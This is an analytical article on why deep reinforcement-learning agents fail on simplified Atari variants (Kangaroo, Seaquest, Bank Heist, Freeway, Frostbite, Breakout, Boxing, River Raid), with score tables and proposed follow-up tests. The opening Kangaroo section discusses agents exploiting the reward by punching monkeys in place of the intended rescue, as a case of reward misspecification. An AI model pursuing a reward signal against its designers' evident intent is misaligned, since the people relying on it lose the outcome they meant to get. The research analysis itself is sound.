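Blüml and colleagues cite Kangaroo as an example of misalignment, where the agent's behaviour doesn't match the goal people intended. The mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her child, but agents prioritise fighting enemies.

But the agent did what its training rewarded. The game awards points for punching monkeys, and agents earned far more of those points than professional testers did. Nobody told the agents about the joey, whereas the human participants in the 2025 study read a page explaining the aim of their game. On this view, the researchers criticised the agent for failing to pursue a goal they had never given it.

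The intended goal is not entirely clear either. In HackAtari's description of Kangaroo, the object is to score as many points as possible while rescuing the baby. An agent that punches monkeys for the whole game pursues points without attempting the rescue. The study's human participants were also asked to maximise their scores, with a bonus payment for doing well. If they had found a way to earn 13,000 points from monkeys, many might have used it.

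Comparing Kangaroo with CoinRun, another game that Delfosse and colleagues discuss, shows why the source of the fault matters. In CoinRun the goal is to reach a coin, but agents learn to run to the end of the level instead. The coin is at the end during training, so the two goals look the same until researchers move it. Learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training is called goal misgeneralisation.

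In Kangaroo, the two goals differ during training. Anyone watching the unaltered game can see the agent punching monkeys on the first floor instead of rescuing the joey. This behaviour is closer to what researchers call reward misspecification, where the reward encourages something other than what the designers wanted.

This defence works well for the original game but less well for the variant. Removing the monkeys doesn't change the rewards for collecting fruit or reaching the joey, so an agent that had learned to find points in general would pursue those instead. Agents that score zero fail by the game's scoring rules as well as by the story in the manual.

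Still, the agent's failure to find the remaining points isn't necessarily a failure to generalise. If it never reached the fruit or the joey in training, it had no evidence that they were worth anything, whereas people could guess that they were.

Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent should not only maximise reward but also learn "to select actions for the right reasons", and that testing it on simpler versions of a game shows whether it has. They contrast their results with the hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues that reward is enough to produce intelligence, and argue that reward has to be combined with human-like assumptions about how the world works and with better tests. For Kangaroo, they suggest inferring the intended goal from human behaviour, or using language models to write rewards based on the objects on the screen.

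Those suggestions partly support the objection, because both would give the agent a better reward, as the progress reward does. Kangaroo is therefore good evidence that a high score can come from behaviour the designers didn't intend, and weaker evidence that agents can't transfer learned skills. The word "misaligned" fits if the standard is the rescue, but fits poorly if it is the score, at least on the original game.

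Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues warn that some changes to a game alter its objective, difficulty or best strategy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. No Danger keeps the scoring rules but removes the agents' main way of earning points, so it changes the best strategy for an agent that relies on punching. For a person already trying to rescue the joey, it mostly removes obstacles.

A fairer test of generalisation would start with agents that already climb. Researchers could train them on the original game with the progress reward, confirm that they regularly reach the joey, and then remove the monkeys and coconuts without further training. If the agents kept climbing, the original reward would look like the main problem. If they stopped, they would have lost a skill they had shown in the original game. Neither the 2024 study nor the 2025 study reports that test.

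## Seaquest without enemies and Bank Heist with two police cars

In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, removing the hazards also removed what had probably been the agents' source of points. The same happens in Seaquest without enemies, where the agents have nothing to shoot. But Bank Heist with two police cars still has banks to rob, each worth a fixed 50 points, so a missing source of points can't explain why every pixel-based agent tested on it scored zero.

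### How Seaquest awards points

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that can move in any direction and fire torpedoes. The aim is to rescue as many divers as possible. Sharks and enemy submarines destroy the player's submarine on contact, but divers are safe to touch. The player starts with one submarine and three in reserve, and earns another for every 10,000 points.

The submarine's oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the submarine blows up if the player doesn't surface in time. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, but rescuing divers earns points only when the player surfaces with six aboard. A player who surfaces with fewer loses one of them.

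Delfosse and colleagues contradict themselves about whether rescuing divers earns points in Seaquest. They write in the main text that the original game rewards only shooting, but in the appendix that rescuing six divers is the only way left to score once the enemies are gone. The appendix must be right, because people later scored more than 12,000 points with nothing to shoot.

### The scores without enemies

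Blüml and colleagues tested all six types of pixel-based agent on this variant. The scores are IQMs, and the last column applies the performance-change formula to them:

| Player | Original | No enemies | 95% interval, no enemies | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 123,623 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −100% |
| MDQN | 18,170 | 1,392 | 676 to 5,015 | −92% |
| i-DQN | 6,336 | 1,134 | 409 to 2,030 | −82% |
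| DQN | 5,916 | 268 | 0 to 717 | −95% |
| PPO | 1,836 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −100% |
| IMPALA | 951 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −100% |
| Random play | 70 | 0 | 0 to 0 | – |
| Study participants | 2,626 | 12,192 | 6,836 to 17,288 | +377% |
| Professional game testers | 42,055 | Not tested | – | – |

C51 scored almost three times as much as the professional testers on the original game and zero on the variant. Two agents that see objects without the background also scored zero on the variant. The one that sees the objects' own pixels fell from 1,656, and the one that sees them as plain shapes fell from 732.

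### Agents that run out of oxygen

According to Delfosse and colleagues, agents in Seaquest usually learn to shoot enemies until the submarine runs out of oxygen. The 2025 scores of PPO and IMPALA on the original game are consistent with this, with narrow intervals of 1,826 to 1,840 for PPO and 945 to 958 for IMPALA. You'd expect such regular scores if each of the four submarines lasts for one tank of oxygen and the agent shoots at a steady rate until the submarine blows up.

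In Seaquest without enemies, an agent can score only by rescuing divers, which requires surfacing. If PPO and IMPALA never surface, they never earned points from rescues in the original game either. Their zeros would then show that the variant removed their only source of points, not that they lost an ability to rescue divers.

C51's result is harder to explain. PPO earned about 460 points per submarine, so C51 can hardly have reached 123,623 points without surfacing for oxygen, even with the dozen or so extra submarines that its score would have earned. But it may have surfaced with fewer than six divers, lost one diver as a penalty and gone back to shooting. In that case, removing the enemies removed its source of points too. If instead it regularly delivered six divers in the original game, it lost that skill when the enemies disappeared. Blüml and colleagues don't report how many rescues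 it made, so the scores fit either explanation.

PPO can score far more than 1,836 points on Seaquest. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues trained it in JAXtari, the rewrite of the Atari games in editable code, for 100 million steps on 2,048 copies of the game at once. It passed 150,000 points before reaching the limit of 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. The longer training, the many parallel games and the lack of sticky actions could all have contributed to the higher score.

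An agent this strong must have learned to surface, so it would be a good one to test without enemies. However, the published tests on JAXtari variants appear to use agents with a tenth of that training, and the results for each variant are available only as a plot. JAXtari can also remove the divers and leave the enemies. Testing the same agent without enemies, and separately without divers, would show how much it depends on each.

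### Why three agents kept a few points

DQN, i-DQN and MDQN must have delivered some full loads of divers, because nothing else in this variant earns points. Their scores fell severely but not to zero, even though they had never trained without enemies.

Their wide intervals suggest that they succeeded in some episodes and failed in others. Blüml and colleagues calculate each interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the agent's episodes and taking the IQM of each sample. MDQN's interval extends to 5,015. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so MDQN must have scored at least that much in one or more episodes, far above its overall figure of 1,392. DQN's interval starts at 0, which would be unlikely unless the agent had scored nothing in roughly half its episodes or more.

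Luck could produce this pattern. An agent with nothing to shoot might wander around, happen to touch six divers and then surface because its oxygen is low. The agents may instead have differed from one another. Blüml and colleagues describe their three seeds as three separately trained agents in one place and as evaluation seeds in another. If there were three trained copies of MDQN, one may have learned to rescue divers while the other two had not. Separate scores for each seed would help show which explanation is right.

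The learning method alone doesn't explain the difference, because C51 scored zero even though it relies on estimates of future points, as DQN, i-DQN and MDQN do. C51 also had the highest score on the original game, so a high score there doesn't predict success without enemies.

### Learning to rescue divers

In the 2024 study, PPO had not learned to score in Seaquest without enemies after 10 million steps, although it made progress on all the other additional variants in the same experiment. Rewards were too rare for it to learn, because a new agent has to collect six divers and surface before it is rewarded for collecting any.

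Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Delfosse and colleagues left the enemies in the game but trained PPO on a reward for rescuing divers instead of the usual score. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the reward as a short program from a description of the game and a list of its objects and their properties. The program detects contact by checking whether the boxes around two objects overlap. PPO learned to earn this reward even with sharks and enemy submarines in the way.

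So PPO can apparently learn to seek out divers if the reward encourages it. The evidence is limited, though, because it is a learning curve without a count of rescued divers. Delfosse and colleagues also don't report how these agents performed without enemies. That test would show whether an agent that already rescues divers keeps rescuing them when there is nothing to shoot.

Another success required no change to the reward. On a variant with unlimited oxygen, PPO learned to surface with groups of divers and to shoot more enemies. More time underwater gives an agent more chances to collect six divers by accident and discover that they earn a reward.

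HackAtari can combine changes, so researchers could train PPO with no enemies and unlimited oxygen. Nothing could then destroy the submarine, and the agent could wander until it had six divers aboard. If it learned to score, limited oxygen would be a large part of why PPO failed when only the enemies were removed.

### How the Bank Heist variant works

In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through maze-like cities and robs banks. Each robbery brings out the police. The player can drop dynamite to destroy police cars, and can refill the petrol tank by entering a new city. The player has four lives and loses one by running out of petrol, getting caught or driving over their own dynamite.

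The Bank Heist variant replaces two banks with police cars that constantly chase the player, but some banks remain, and each one robbed earns 50 points. The police cars may be worth points as well. JAXtari has an option that replaces the reward for blowing up a police car with a 500-point penalty, which implies that the normal game awards points for it.

No C51 agent was available for this game, so Blüml and colleagues tested five types of pixel-based agent:

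| Player | Original | Two police cars | 95% interval, two police cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDQN | 1,319 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| i-DQN | 1,291 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| DQN | 1,064 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| PPO | 1,062 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| IMPALA | 388 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Object-based agent A | 1,163 | 61 | 42 to 91 |
| Object-based agent B | 720 | 108 | 80 to 133 |
| Random play | 13 | 0 | 0 to 29 |
| Study participants | 269 | 242 | 72 to 470 |
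| Professional game testers | 753 | Not tested | – |

Agents A and B appear to be the two that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. The other four object-based agents scored zero. If all of A's and B's points came from banks, A robbed about one per episode and B about two. That is poor play, but both had trained only on the original game, so at least some of what an agent learns there can still earn points on the variant.

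Random play also has an IQM of zero, but its interval reaches 29, so it must have scored in some episodes. The five pixel-based agents' intervals suggest that they scored in few episodes, if any. They were apparently no better than random play at robbing banks, and they may have been worse.

### What might stop agents from robbing a bank

The police may catch the agents almost immediately. In training, police cars appeared only after a robbery, so the agents could reach their first bank without being chased. In the variant, the chase begins at once. But most of these agents scored more than 1,000 points on the original game, which takes many robberies and presumably many escapes, so they can probably evade a nearby police car at least some of the time.

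The agents may fail anyway because they have memorised an opening. Training episodes begin in much the same way, apart from sticky actions and up to 30 idle moves, so an agent may learn a fixed route to the first few banks. The variant replaces two banks with police cars, and the usual route could lead into one. JAXtari has an option to restore fully random bank positions, which suggests that its default positions follow a pattern an agent could learn.

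The agents may instead spend the whole game fleeing. In training, a nearby police car often meant a lost life, so it was useful to keep away. With two cars always in pursuit, an agent that learned to do this might never approach a bank. It could survive until its petrol ran out, or longer if it escaped into a new city.

People, random play and two object-based agents all scored on the variant, which rules out the simplest explanation for a zero, that no points can be earned there. The published scores don't rule out the other explanations. Episode lengths would help distinguish between them, since an agent that gets caught at once has short episodes and one that flees successfully has long ones. A record of how each life ended would also help.

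A small change to the variant would test whether the agent had memorised an opening. Researchers could start the agent on the normal game and add the two police cars only after its first robbery. If the agent kept robbing banks, the unfamiliar start would be the likely cause of the zeros. If it stopped, the constant chase would be a better explanation.

JAXtari includes the same two-police-car variant, but Bank Heist is not among the 15 games in its published tests. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues do say that agents find the same shortcut in Bank Heist on JAXtari as on the original emulator, but they don't describe it, so it is hard to tell whether it is related to the zeros.

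### Whether the variant is easier

Blüml and colleagues call all 15 variants in their human study simplifications, meaning changes that let people do at least as well as before. The Bank Heist variant is a doubtful case because, as they acknowledge, a player's score could rise or fall depending on how well the player escapes the police.

People's average fell from 269 to 242, a performance change of about −5%. The intervals run from 98 to 506 for the original and from 72 to 470 for the variant, so these averages do not rule out a substantial change in either direction. Since the same people played both versions, comparing each person's two scores would give a more precise estimate.

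The scores may also make the variant look easier than it is. At 50 points per bank, 242 points is about five robberies. Blüml and colleagues say that each bank is worth more than in the original, so people who scored slightly less in total probably robbed fewer banks. The human study logged every action and reward, so counting the robberies in those logs would show whether they did.

Random play did worse too, falling from 13 points to 0 despite the higher rewards. A random player has no learned habits that a change could disrupt, so a fall would suggest that the game itself is harder. But the intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence. People had practice on the original and probably a description of the change, which may have made up for some added difficulty.

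Bank Heist with two police cars is probably somewhat harder than the original, so it is a poor example of agents failing at an easier game. But the added difficulty doesn't easily explain scores of zero. Four of the five pixel-based agents outscored professional testers on the original, yet failed to rob a bank in nearly all their episodes on the variant. Ordinary players kept about 90% of their score on the same variant.

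Training agents directly on the variant would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty, but neither study reports doing so for Bank Heist. PPO would have a better chance of learning this variant than Seaquest without enemies, because even random play sometimes earns points in it.

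## Freeway with stopped cars and Frostbite with still ice

Two police cars probably make Bank Heist harder, and that may explain some of its zeros. Stopping the traffic in Freeway makes that game easier. The chicken still earns a point for every crossing, and human players cross about twice as often, yet several agents that cross more than 30 times in normal traffic never reach the other side. Agents also score close to zero in Frostbite when the ice is still, although an earlier version of the same change lowered their scores very little.

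### Two ways to stop the traffic

The chicken in Freeway can move up, move down or stay still. The Farama Foundation lists only these three actions for the game, and Blüml and colleagues used only these in their tests. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back down the road. In JAXAtari, the software package for the JAXtari rewrite, the chicken then can't move for 28 frames, or just under half a second. A game lasts a little over two minutes, or about 2,000 decisions, however well the player does.

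Blüml and colleagues tested two variants with stationary cars, "stop all cars edge" and "stop all cars". According to HackAtari's list of modifications, the first stops the cars at the side of the screen. The closest match for the second in the current list, presumably the same variant under a newer name, stops them on the road so that they form a tunnel for the player. The two variants are called "edge" and "tunnel" below.

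The scores are IQMs, with 95% intervals in brackets. The six rows after MDQN are the object-based agents.

| Player | Original | Edge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 6 (1 to 13) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| C51 | 32 | 34 (22 to 40) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| PPO | 31 | 39 (37 to 39) | 7.6 (0 to 20) |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 (6 to 19) | 35 (29 to 38) |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 (0 to 6) | 0 (0 to 1) |
| MDQN | 34 | 40 (39 to 40) | 0.4 (0 to 1) |
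| Objects' own pixels, no background | 33 | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| Objects as plain shapes | 33 | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| Shapes shaded by type of object | 32 | 7 (0 to 19) | 32 (20 to 40) |
| Separate layer for each type | 33 | 22 (6 to 37) | 19 (4 to 36) |
| List of objects, neural network | 31 | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| List of objects, decision trees (SCoBots) | 30 | 41 (41 to 41) | 41 (41 to 41) |
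| Random play | 0 | 0.3 (0 to 1) | 0.5 (0 to 1) |
| Study participants | 18 | Not tested | 36 (32 to 39) |
| Professional game testers | 30 | Not tested | Not tested |

An agent that plays at random never crosses the road in normal traffic but sometimes does when the cars are stopped, which is good evidence that both variants are easier. DQN and C51 did worse than random play on the tunnel variant.

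Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues write that Atari agents "frequently fail completely" on trivially simplified tasks. The Freeway results partly support this. Of the 24 agent results on the two variants, 11 are below one crossing per game, but six are higher than the same agent's score in normal traffic. An agent's success on one variant also doesn't predict its success on the other. MDQN crossed 40 times with the cars at the edge and almost never with the cars in a tunnel, while IMPALA did much better in the tunnel.

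SCoBots scored 41 in almost every game on both variants. That is one crossing every 3.3 seconds, probably close to the maximum possible in the time limit. An agent could reach this score by holding the joystick up for the whole game and ignoring the cars. The score therefore shows that the SCoBots agent didn't get stuck, but it is weak evidence that decision trees handle traffic better than neural networks do.

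### Averages that describe no agent

PPO scored 7.6 on the tunnel variant, but there may be no PPO agent that typically crosses seven or eight times per game. The unrounded score is 7.56, and an IQM over 30 episodes averages the middle 16, so those 16 episodes contained 121 crossings in total.

Suppose one of three trained copies of PPO crosses about 40 times in each of its ten episodes, and the other two copies never cross. Dropping the seven highest and seven lowest scores leaves 13 zeros and three scores near 40, which add up to 121 if they are 40, 40 and 41. Repeatedly drawing random samples from such episodes also gives an interval of about 0 to 20, which matches the published one.

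The results for the agent that sees shapes shaded by type fit the reverse pattern, in which two copies cross about 40 times per game and the third never does. Those scores would give an IQM of about 32 and an interval of about 20 to 40, which again match the published values. Other mixtures of scores could produce the same summaries, and it is unclear whether the three seeds were separately trained copies. But a single policy would be unlikely to cross about 40 times in some episodes and never in others when every episode starts in nearly the same way. The idle moves at the start of each episode normally let the cars shift, but they have no effect when the cars can't move.

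For the same reason, 30 episodes on a still road provide much less evidence than 30 independent tests. If a policy fails in the first episode, it will probably fail in the next nine, because the picture is almost the same each time. C51's interval of 0 to 0 means that its episodes had the same result, but it is little evidence of whether another C51 agent, trained from a different random start, would also fail.

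### How an agent could get stuck

One hypothesis is that the agent gets stuck because the picture has stopped changing. In normal traffic, the agent may learn to wait when a car is close to the chicken's path. This works because the car moves on, the picture changes and the policy then selects the up action.

When the cars are stopped, an agent can repeat the same action for the whole game. If the chicken waits, nothing on the screen moves, so the next input, a stack of four frames, is identical to the last one. A policy that always picks the same action for the same input will then wait again, and no moving car ever changes the input. The chicken could also get caught in a short loop, stepping up on one input and back down on the next.

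A chicken with a stopped car directly above it would be in a worse position. If the policy always chooses up, the chicken hits the car, gets knocked back, walks up and hits it again. Sticky actions can't help, because they only repeat the previous action, which was already up. Random actions can't help either, because none of the three actions moves the chicken sideways, so even a perfect player would score zero.

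But people averaged 36 crossings on the tunnel variant, and SCoBots made 41 on both, so no car can have permanently blocked the chicken's path. If agents got stuck, the road ahead was probably open, and they may have stopped because a car parked beside the path looked like one about to arrive.

Sticky actions have almost no effect on a waiting chicken, because the repeated action and the new one are both "wait". The one-in-a-thousand chance of a random action has slightly more effect. Over 2,000 decisions, it produces about two random actions per game, each with a one-in-three chance of being "up", so the chicken takes at least one unplanned upward step in about half of all games.

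Whether one step is enough depends on the size of the trap:

- If the policy waits only at the exact starting position, one step frees the chicken and it crosses. It then returns to the start, sees the same picture and gets stuck again. This would give about two crossings in every three games.
- If the policy also waits one step further up, or goes back down, a single step achieves nothing. A full crossing takes about 40 upward moves, far more than two random actions can supply, and the score stays at zero.

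The first case would produce scores like those of MDQN and i-DQN on the tunnel variant, and the second would produce scores like those of DQN and C51. This similarity is weak evidence for either case, because random play also scores about 0.5 and many other failures would produce a zero.

If the hypothesis is right, agents that choose somewhat randomly should also escape more often. Four of the agents pick the action with the highest estimate, but PPO and IMPALA may draw their actions from learned probabilities during testing. If they do, even a 2% chance of "up" would soon move the chicken. PPO and IMPALA were the only pixel-based agents to score above one on the tunnel variant. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because C51 and MDQN did well on the edge variant while IMPALA did badly, and three object-based agents trained with PPO scored zero on both variants.

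Blüml and colleagues published scores but not the chicken's position, so it remains a hypothesis that the agent gets stuck. HackAtari has an option that hides and disables every car, which makes this easy to test. If the agent still waits beside the empty road, the stopped cars aren't the cause, but if it crosses, they probably are. Another easy test would be to raise the rate of random actions from 0.1% to 5%. The agent would then take about 100 random actions per game, enough to free it repeatedly if it gets stuck in only a few positions, but too few to move it across the road by themselves.

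### Traffic that keeps moving

No agent scored zero in the Freeway variants where cars kept moving. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on one such variant, aligned cars, in which all ten cars move at the same speed, five in a line from left to right and five in a line from right to left. Agents trained on the original game fell from 31.4 ± 1.5 to 20.4 ± 0.7, a loss of about a third. Agents trained on the variant reached 29.1 ± 1.8, so the new pattern is only slightly harder to learn. People scored about the same on both versions, 21.7 on the original and 22.4 with aligned cars.

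The aligned cars disrupt the agents' timing, but the road clears once they pass, so an agent that waits too long loses only a few seconds. An agent can lose the game if it waits for a parked car to move.

The 2025 tests include a variant that temporarily stops one randomly chosen car while the others keep moving. All 12 types of agent scored between 15 and 24. i-DQN scored 16 and the neural network that reads a list of objects scored 15, although both scored zero on the edge and tunnel variants. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since a car that stops in the chicken's path delays any player. The result fits the idea that movement frees a waiting agent, but a road with one stopped car also looks more like the training game than a road with ten, and that alone could explain the difference.

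Recolouring the cars also lowers scores, but not to zero. In the 2024 study, PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when every car was black, while PPO agents trained on black cars scored 32.7. In the 2025 tests, the pixel-based agents scored from 10 (DQN) to 28 (IMPALA). Five of the six object-based agents kept their scores, but the score of the sixth, which sees the objects' own pixels, fell from 33 to 23.

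People's scores in the 2024 study rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when the cars turned black. Black cars are hardly easier to avoid, so some of that gain probably came from practice. A practice effect of this size would explain only part of the improvement on the tunnel variant, where the 2025 participants doubled their score.

### Using stopped cars to teach the game

In the 2024 study, stopped cars helped an agent learn. Delfosse and colleagues had found that C51 failed to learn Freeway within 10 million steps if it chose a new action on every frame instead of every fourth frame. A new agent chooses almost at random, and when it chooses on every frame, its steps up and down cancel out more quickly. It may therefore never get through the traffic and discover that reaching the far side scores a point.

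They therefore used a curriculum, training the agent on an easier task before the real one. C51 trained for the first 7 million steps on a version with stopped cars, where it found its first rewards within a million steps. It then trained for 3 million steps on the normal game and learned to avoid the traffic. The published result is a learning curve without a final score, so it shows that the method worked but not how well the finished agent played.

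This experiment shows that C51 can learn to cross a road with stopped cars, which makes the zeros in Freeway more informative than those in Donkey Kong, Kangaroo and Seaquest, where PPO failed even when it trained on the variant. In the 2025 tests, a C51 agent that already crossed 32 times per game in moving traffic scored zero on the tunnel variant. Unless the cars in the 2024 version stopped in places that made crossing much easier, the agent failed to apply its crossing skill to a task that C51 can learn.

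Nothing suggests that the two directions are equally hard, though. The curriculum agent had 3 million steps to adjust to moving cars, while the 2025 agents had no training on stopped ones. A little training on stopped cars might be enough for the 2025 agents to adapt, since an agent that crosses once by accident is rewarded immediately.

### Frostbite on still ice

In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across a river on ice floes that drift sideways. Landing on floes earns points and adds blocks to the igloo, and catching fish earns extra points. A player who misses a floe falls into the water, and birds can push the player in.

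Blüml and colleagues used a Frostbite variant in which the ice floes don't move. Players can still earn points from the floes and fish, and people improved by a factor of more than five, although the wide intervals make the exact gain uncertain.

| Player | Original | Still ice | 95% interval, still ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,431 | 198 | 43 to 461 |
| C51 | 5,165 | 22 | 0 to 63 |
| PPO | 301 | 9 | 0 to 28 |
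| IMPALA | 281 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| i-DQN | 6,198 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| MDQN | 8,349 | 28 | 12 to 58 |
| List of objects, neural network | 2,821 | 60 | 43 to 75 |
| List of objects, decision trees (SCoBots) | 1,931 | 70 | 60 to 80 |
| Random play | 71 | 7.5 | 1 to 28 |
| Study participants | 1,373 | 7,540 | 1,369 to 15,306 |
| Professional game testers | 4,335 | Not tested | – |

The other four object-based agents scored between 265 and 290 on the original and between 1 and 28 on still ice.

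i-DQN and MDQN had both outscored the professional testers on drifting ice. i-DQN then scored nothing, and MDQN lost more than 99% of its score. Only DQN and the two agents that read a list of objects did clearly better than random play. SCoBots, which did so well in still traffic, lost about 96% of its score here. Going up is enough to cross an open road, but a player on the ice has to jump to the right place.

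The Frostbite agents may have been waiting on the shore for a floe to drift within reach, as a Freeway agent might wait for a stopped car to pass. Or they may have jumped with the timing that works on moving ice and landed in the water. An agent that jumps badly should die quickly, while one that waits should survive much longer, so episode length would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why the earlier still ice did little harm

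Delfosse and colleagues had also frozen the ice in 2024, with a much milder result:

| Player | Trained or practised on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agents | Original | Original | 313 ± 13 |
| PPO agents | Original | Still ice | 265 ± 25 |
| PPO agents | Still ice | Still ice | 991 ± 390 |
| People | Original | Original | 4,916 ± 3,278 |
| People | Original | Still ice | 29,360 ± 19,120 |
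| Random play | None | Still ice | 59 ± 43 |

PPO lost about 15% of its score in this test and about 97% in the later one. The layout of the ice is a more likely reason for the difference than the networks or test settings, though those may have differed too. The amount of training is an unlikely reason, because PPO scored about the same on the original game in both studies, 313 after the shorter training and 301 after the longer.

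The 2024 study froze the floes with an option called "static60", where the 60 looks like a fixed position on the screen. The 2025 study used "reposition_floes_easy", one of three still layouts that HackAtari now labels easy, medium and hard. The names don't specify exactly where the floes stop. Random play scored 71 points on drifting ice, 59 on the earlier still ice and only 7.5 on the later still ice. A random player has learned no timing that still ice could disrupt, so the later layout must allow far fewer landings by chance.

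Still ice is therefore not enough to cause a collapse in Frostbite. In the earlier layout, the floes may have stopped where an agent's usual jumps land, so it kept earning points. In the later one, the same jumps may have landed in the water. The "easy" layout would then be easy for a person, who can see the floes and walk to the right spot before jumping, but it may be the harder of the two for an agent that repeats a practised sequence.

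Researchers could check this by testing the same PPO agents on all the still layouts, with a random baseline for each. If the agents' scores rose and fell with those of random play, the layouts would differ mainly in how often careless jumps succeed. If the agents scored very poorly on a layout where random play did well, something in their learned behaviour would be the cause.

In the 2024 results, agents trained on drifting ice kept most of their score when the ice was still, but they gained nothing from a change that made much higher scores possible. PPO agents that trained on the still ice scored 991, more than three times what PPO earned on the original, and people's scores rose sixfold.

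## Small visual changes in Breakout, Boxing, River Raid and Space Invaders

Recolouring an object, unlike parking the cars or stopping the ice, doesn't change a game's rules, points or movement, and people barely notice some of these colour changes. The effect on trained agents ranges from no loss to scores well below random play.

Most of the scores below are IQMs from the large 2025 comparison of agents. Others come from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of object-based agents, called the masking study here. It cites 2018 work by Jesse Farebrother and colleagues, who had already warned that agents like DQN often overfit to the game they train on and struggle with variations of it.

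### How colour affects an agent that sees in grey

Agents that play from pixels see the screen in grey, so it may seem odd that colour matters to them at all. But converting a picture to grey keeps the brightness of each colour. The standard formula is:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

In grayscale, on a scale from 0 to 255, pure red becomes 76, pure green 150 and white 255. A white figure on a pure green floor is therefore 105 steps lighter than the floor, while a pure red figure is 74 steps darker. Changing the figure from white to red reverses the contrast that the network receives, although a person still sees the same figure.

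The first layer of the network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter multiplies the brightness of the pixels under it by learned weights and adds up the results. A filter whose weights respond to light figures on a darker floor produces a large positive total for the white figure and a negative total for the red one. These networks typically replace negative totals with zero, so later layers receive no signal from that filter for the red figure.

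The same arithmetic can make a striking colour change harmless, because two very different colours can have the same brightness and so give the agent the same input. Neither study measured what happened inside the networks, so this explanation of the scores is plausible but untested.

### Red bricks and a red ball in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and loses one of five lives when the ball gets past. One variant turns every brick red. Another turns the paddle and ball red, though according to the masking study, the paddle becomes only a little redder than normal.

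| Player | Original | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| MDQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| Random play | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Study participants | 8 | Not tested | 10 |
| Professional game testers | 31 | Not tested | Not tested |

In Breakout, PPO scored as well as before when the bricks were red, but lost 99% of its score when the paddle and ball were red, falling to 4 points. With five lives, that is less than one brick per life. In practice, the agent can no longer play, though its score did not collapse to zero and is still slightly above that of random play.

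The difference seems to depend on what the agent needs to see. The number of altered pixels can't explain it, because the bricks cover far more of the screen than the paddle and ball do. The ball is only a pixel or two across once the frame has been shrunk to 84 by 84, and an agent that loses sight of it can't return it. The bricks' colours matter much less, because their positions already show where the wall is.

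i-DQN is an exception, since it lost about 60% of its score when the bricks turned red. IMPALA is an exception in the other direction. It kept a quarter of its score with a red paddle and ball, which was still more than twice what the professional testers earned on the original. Its more complex network may have helped, but the PPO agents may have used a similar one.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a better way to separate the size of a change from its relevance. It recolours either Breakout's bricks or the score display and the wall above, which cover a similar number of pixels. Every million training steps, it tests ten agents for each of four learning methods, so a single unusual agent would have little influence on the result.

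In Amidar, a maze game, an agent can also be more sensitive to changes in some objects than in others. In the masking study, PPO's score fell from 566 to 163 when the player's character became a paint roller, but stayed at 555 when the enemies became pigs. This resembles Breakout, where the objects closest to the action mattered most. But in the larger comparison, i-DQN showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling from 666 to 529 with the paint roller and to 70 with the pigs. Which objects matter most seems to depend on the agent as well as the game.

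### An even fight in Boxing

In Boxing, each boxer earns points by landing punches, and a boxer who reaches 100 points wins by knockout. The agent's final score is its points minus its opponent's, so it can range from −100 to 100. A score of zero means the two boxers tied.

In Boxing, the player normally controls a white boxer against a black one. One variant turns the player's boxer red, and another swaps the two boxers' positions.

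| Player | Original | Red player | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 92 | −2 | 47 |
| C51 | 77 | −7 | −16 |
| PPO | 99 | −1 | 57 |
| IMPALA | 94 | −3 | 94 |
| i-DQN | 96 | −2 | 67 |
| MDQN | 95 | −2 | 46 |
| Random play | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Study participants | −3 | −1 | Not tested |
| Professional game testers | 12 | Not tested | Not tested |

All six agents went from winning easily to narrowly losing. In greyscale, red is much closer to the opponent's black than white is, so the network may treat the player as a second opponent. The PPO agents in the masking study trained for a fifth as long and also faced a blue opponent. Their score fell from 93 to 9.

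A Boxing score near zero gives little information about how the agent fights, because only the difference between the two boxers' totals is published. Each boxer may have landed 40 punches, or the agent may have spent the match in a corner where neither could reach the other. Separate totals would distinguish these cases.

The participants' scores also show why a report has to give scores for the original game beside those for the variant. With a red boxer, people and agents both scored a point or two below zero. With the original white boxer, people had done no better, but the agents had won by 77 to 99 points.

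### Worse than random play in River Raid

In River Raid, the player flies a jet up a river, shooting targets and refuelling along the way. Hitting the riverbank or most other objects destroys the jet, and the player has three more in reserve. The 2025 comparison tested five pixel-based agents with a different set of colours:

| Player | Original | New colours | 95% interval, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
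| DQN | 14,030 | 439 | 405 to 475 |
| PPO | 16,186 | 368 | 256 to 480 |
| IMPALA | 17,421 | 721 | 592 to 888 |
| i-DQN | 11,251 | 379 | 302 to 461 |
| MDQN | 15,340 | 234 | 138 to 427 |
| Random play | 1,534 | 1,476 | 1,341 to 1,637 |
| Study participants | 2,407 | Not tested | – |
| Professional game testers | 17,118 | Not tested | – |

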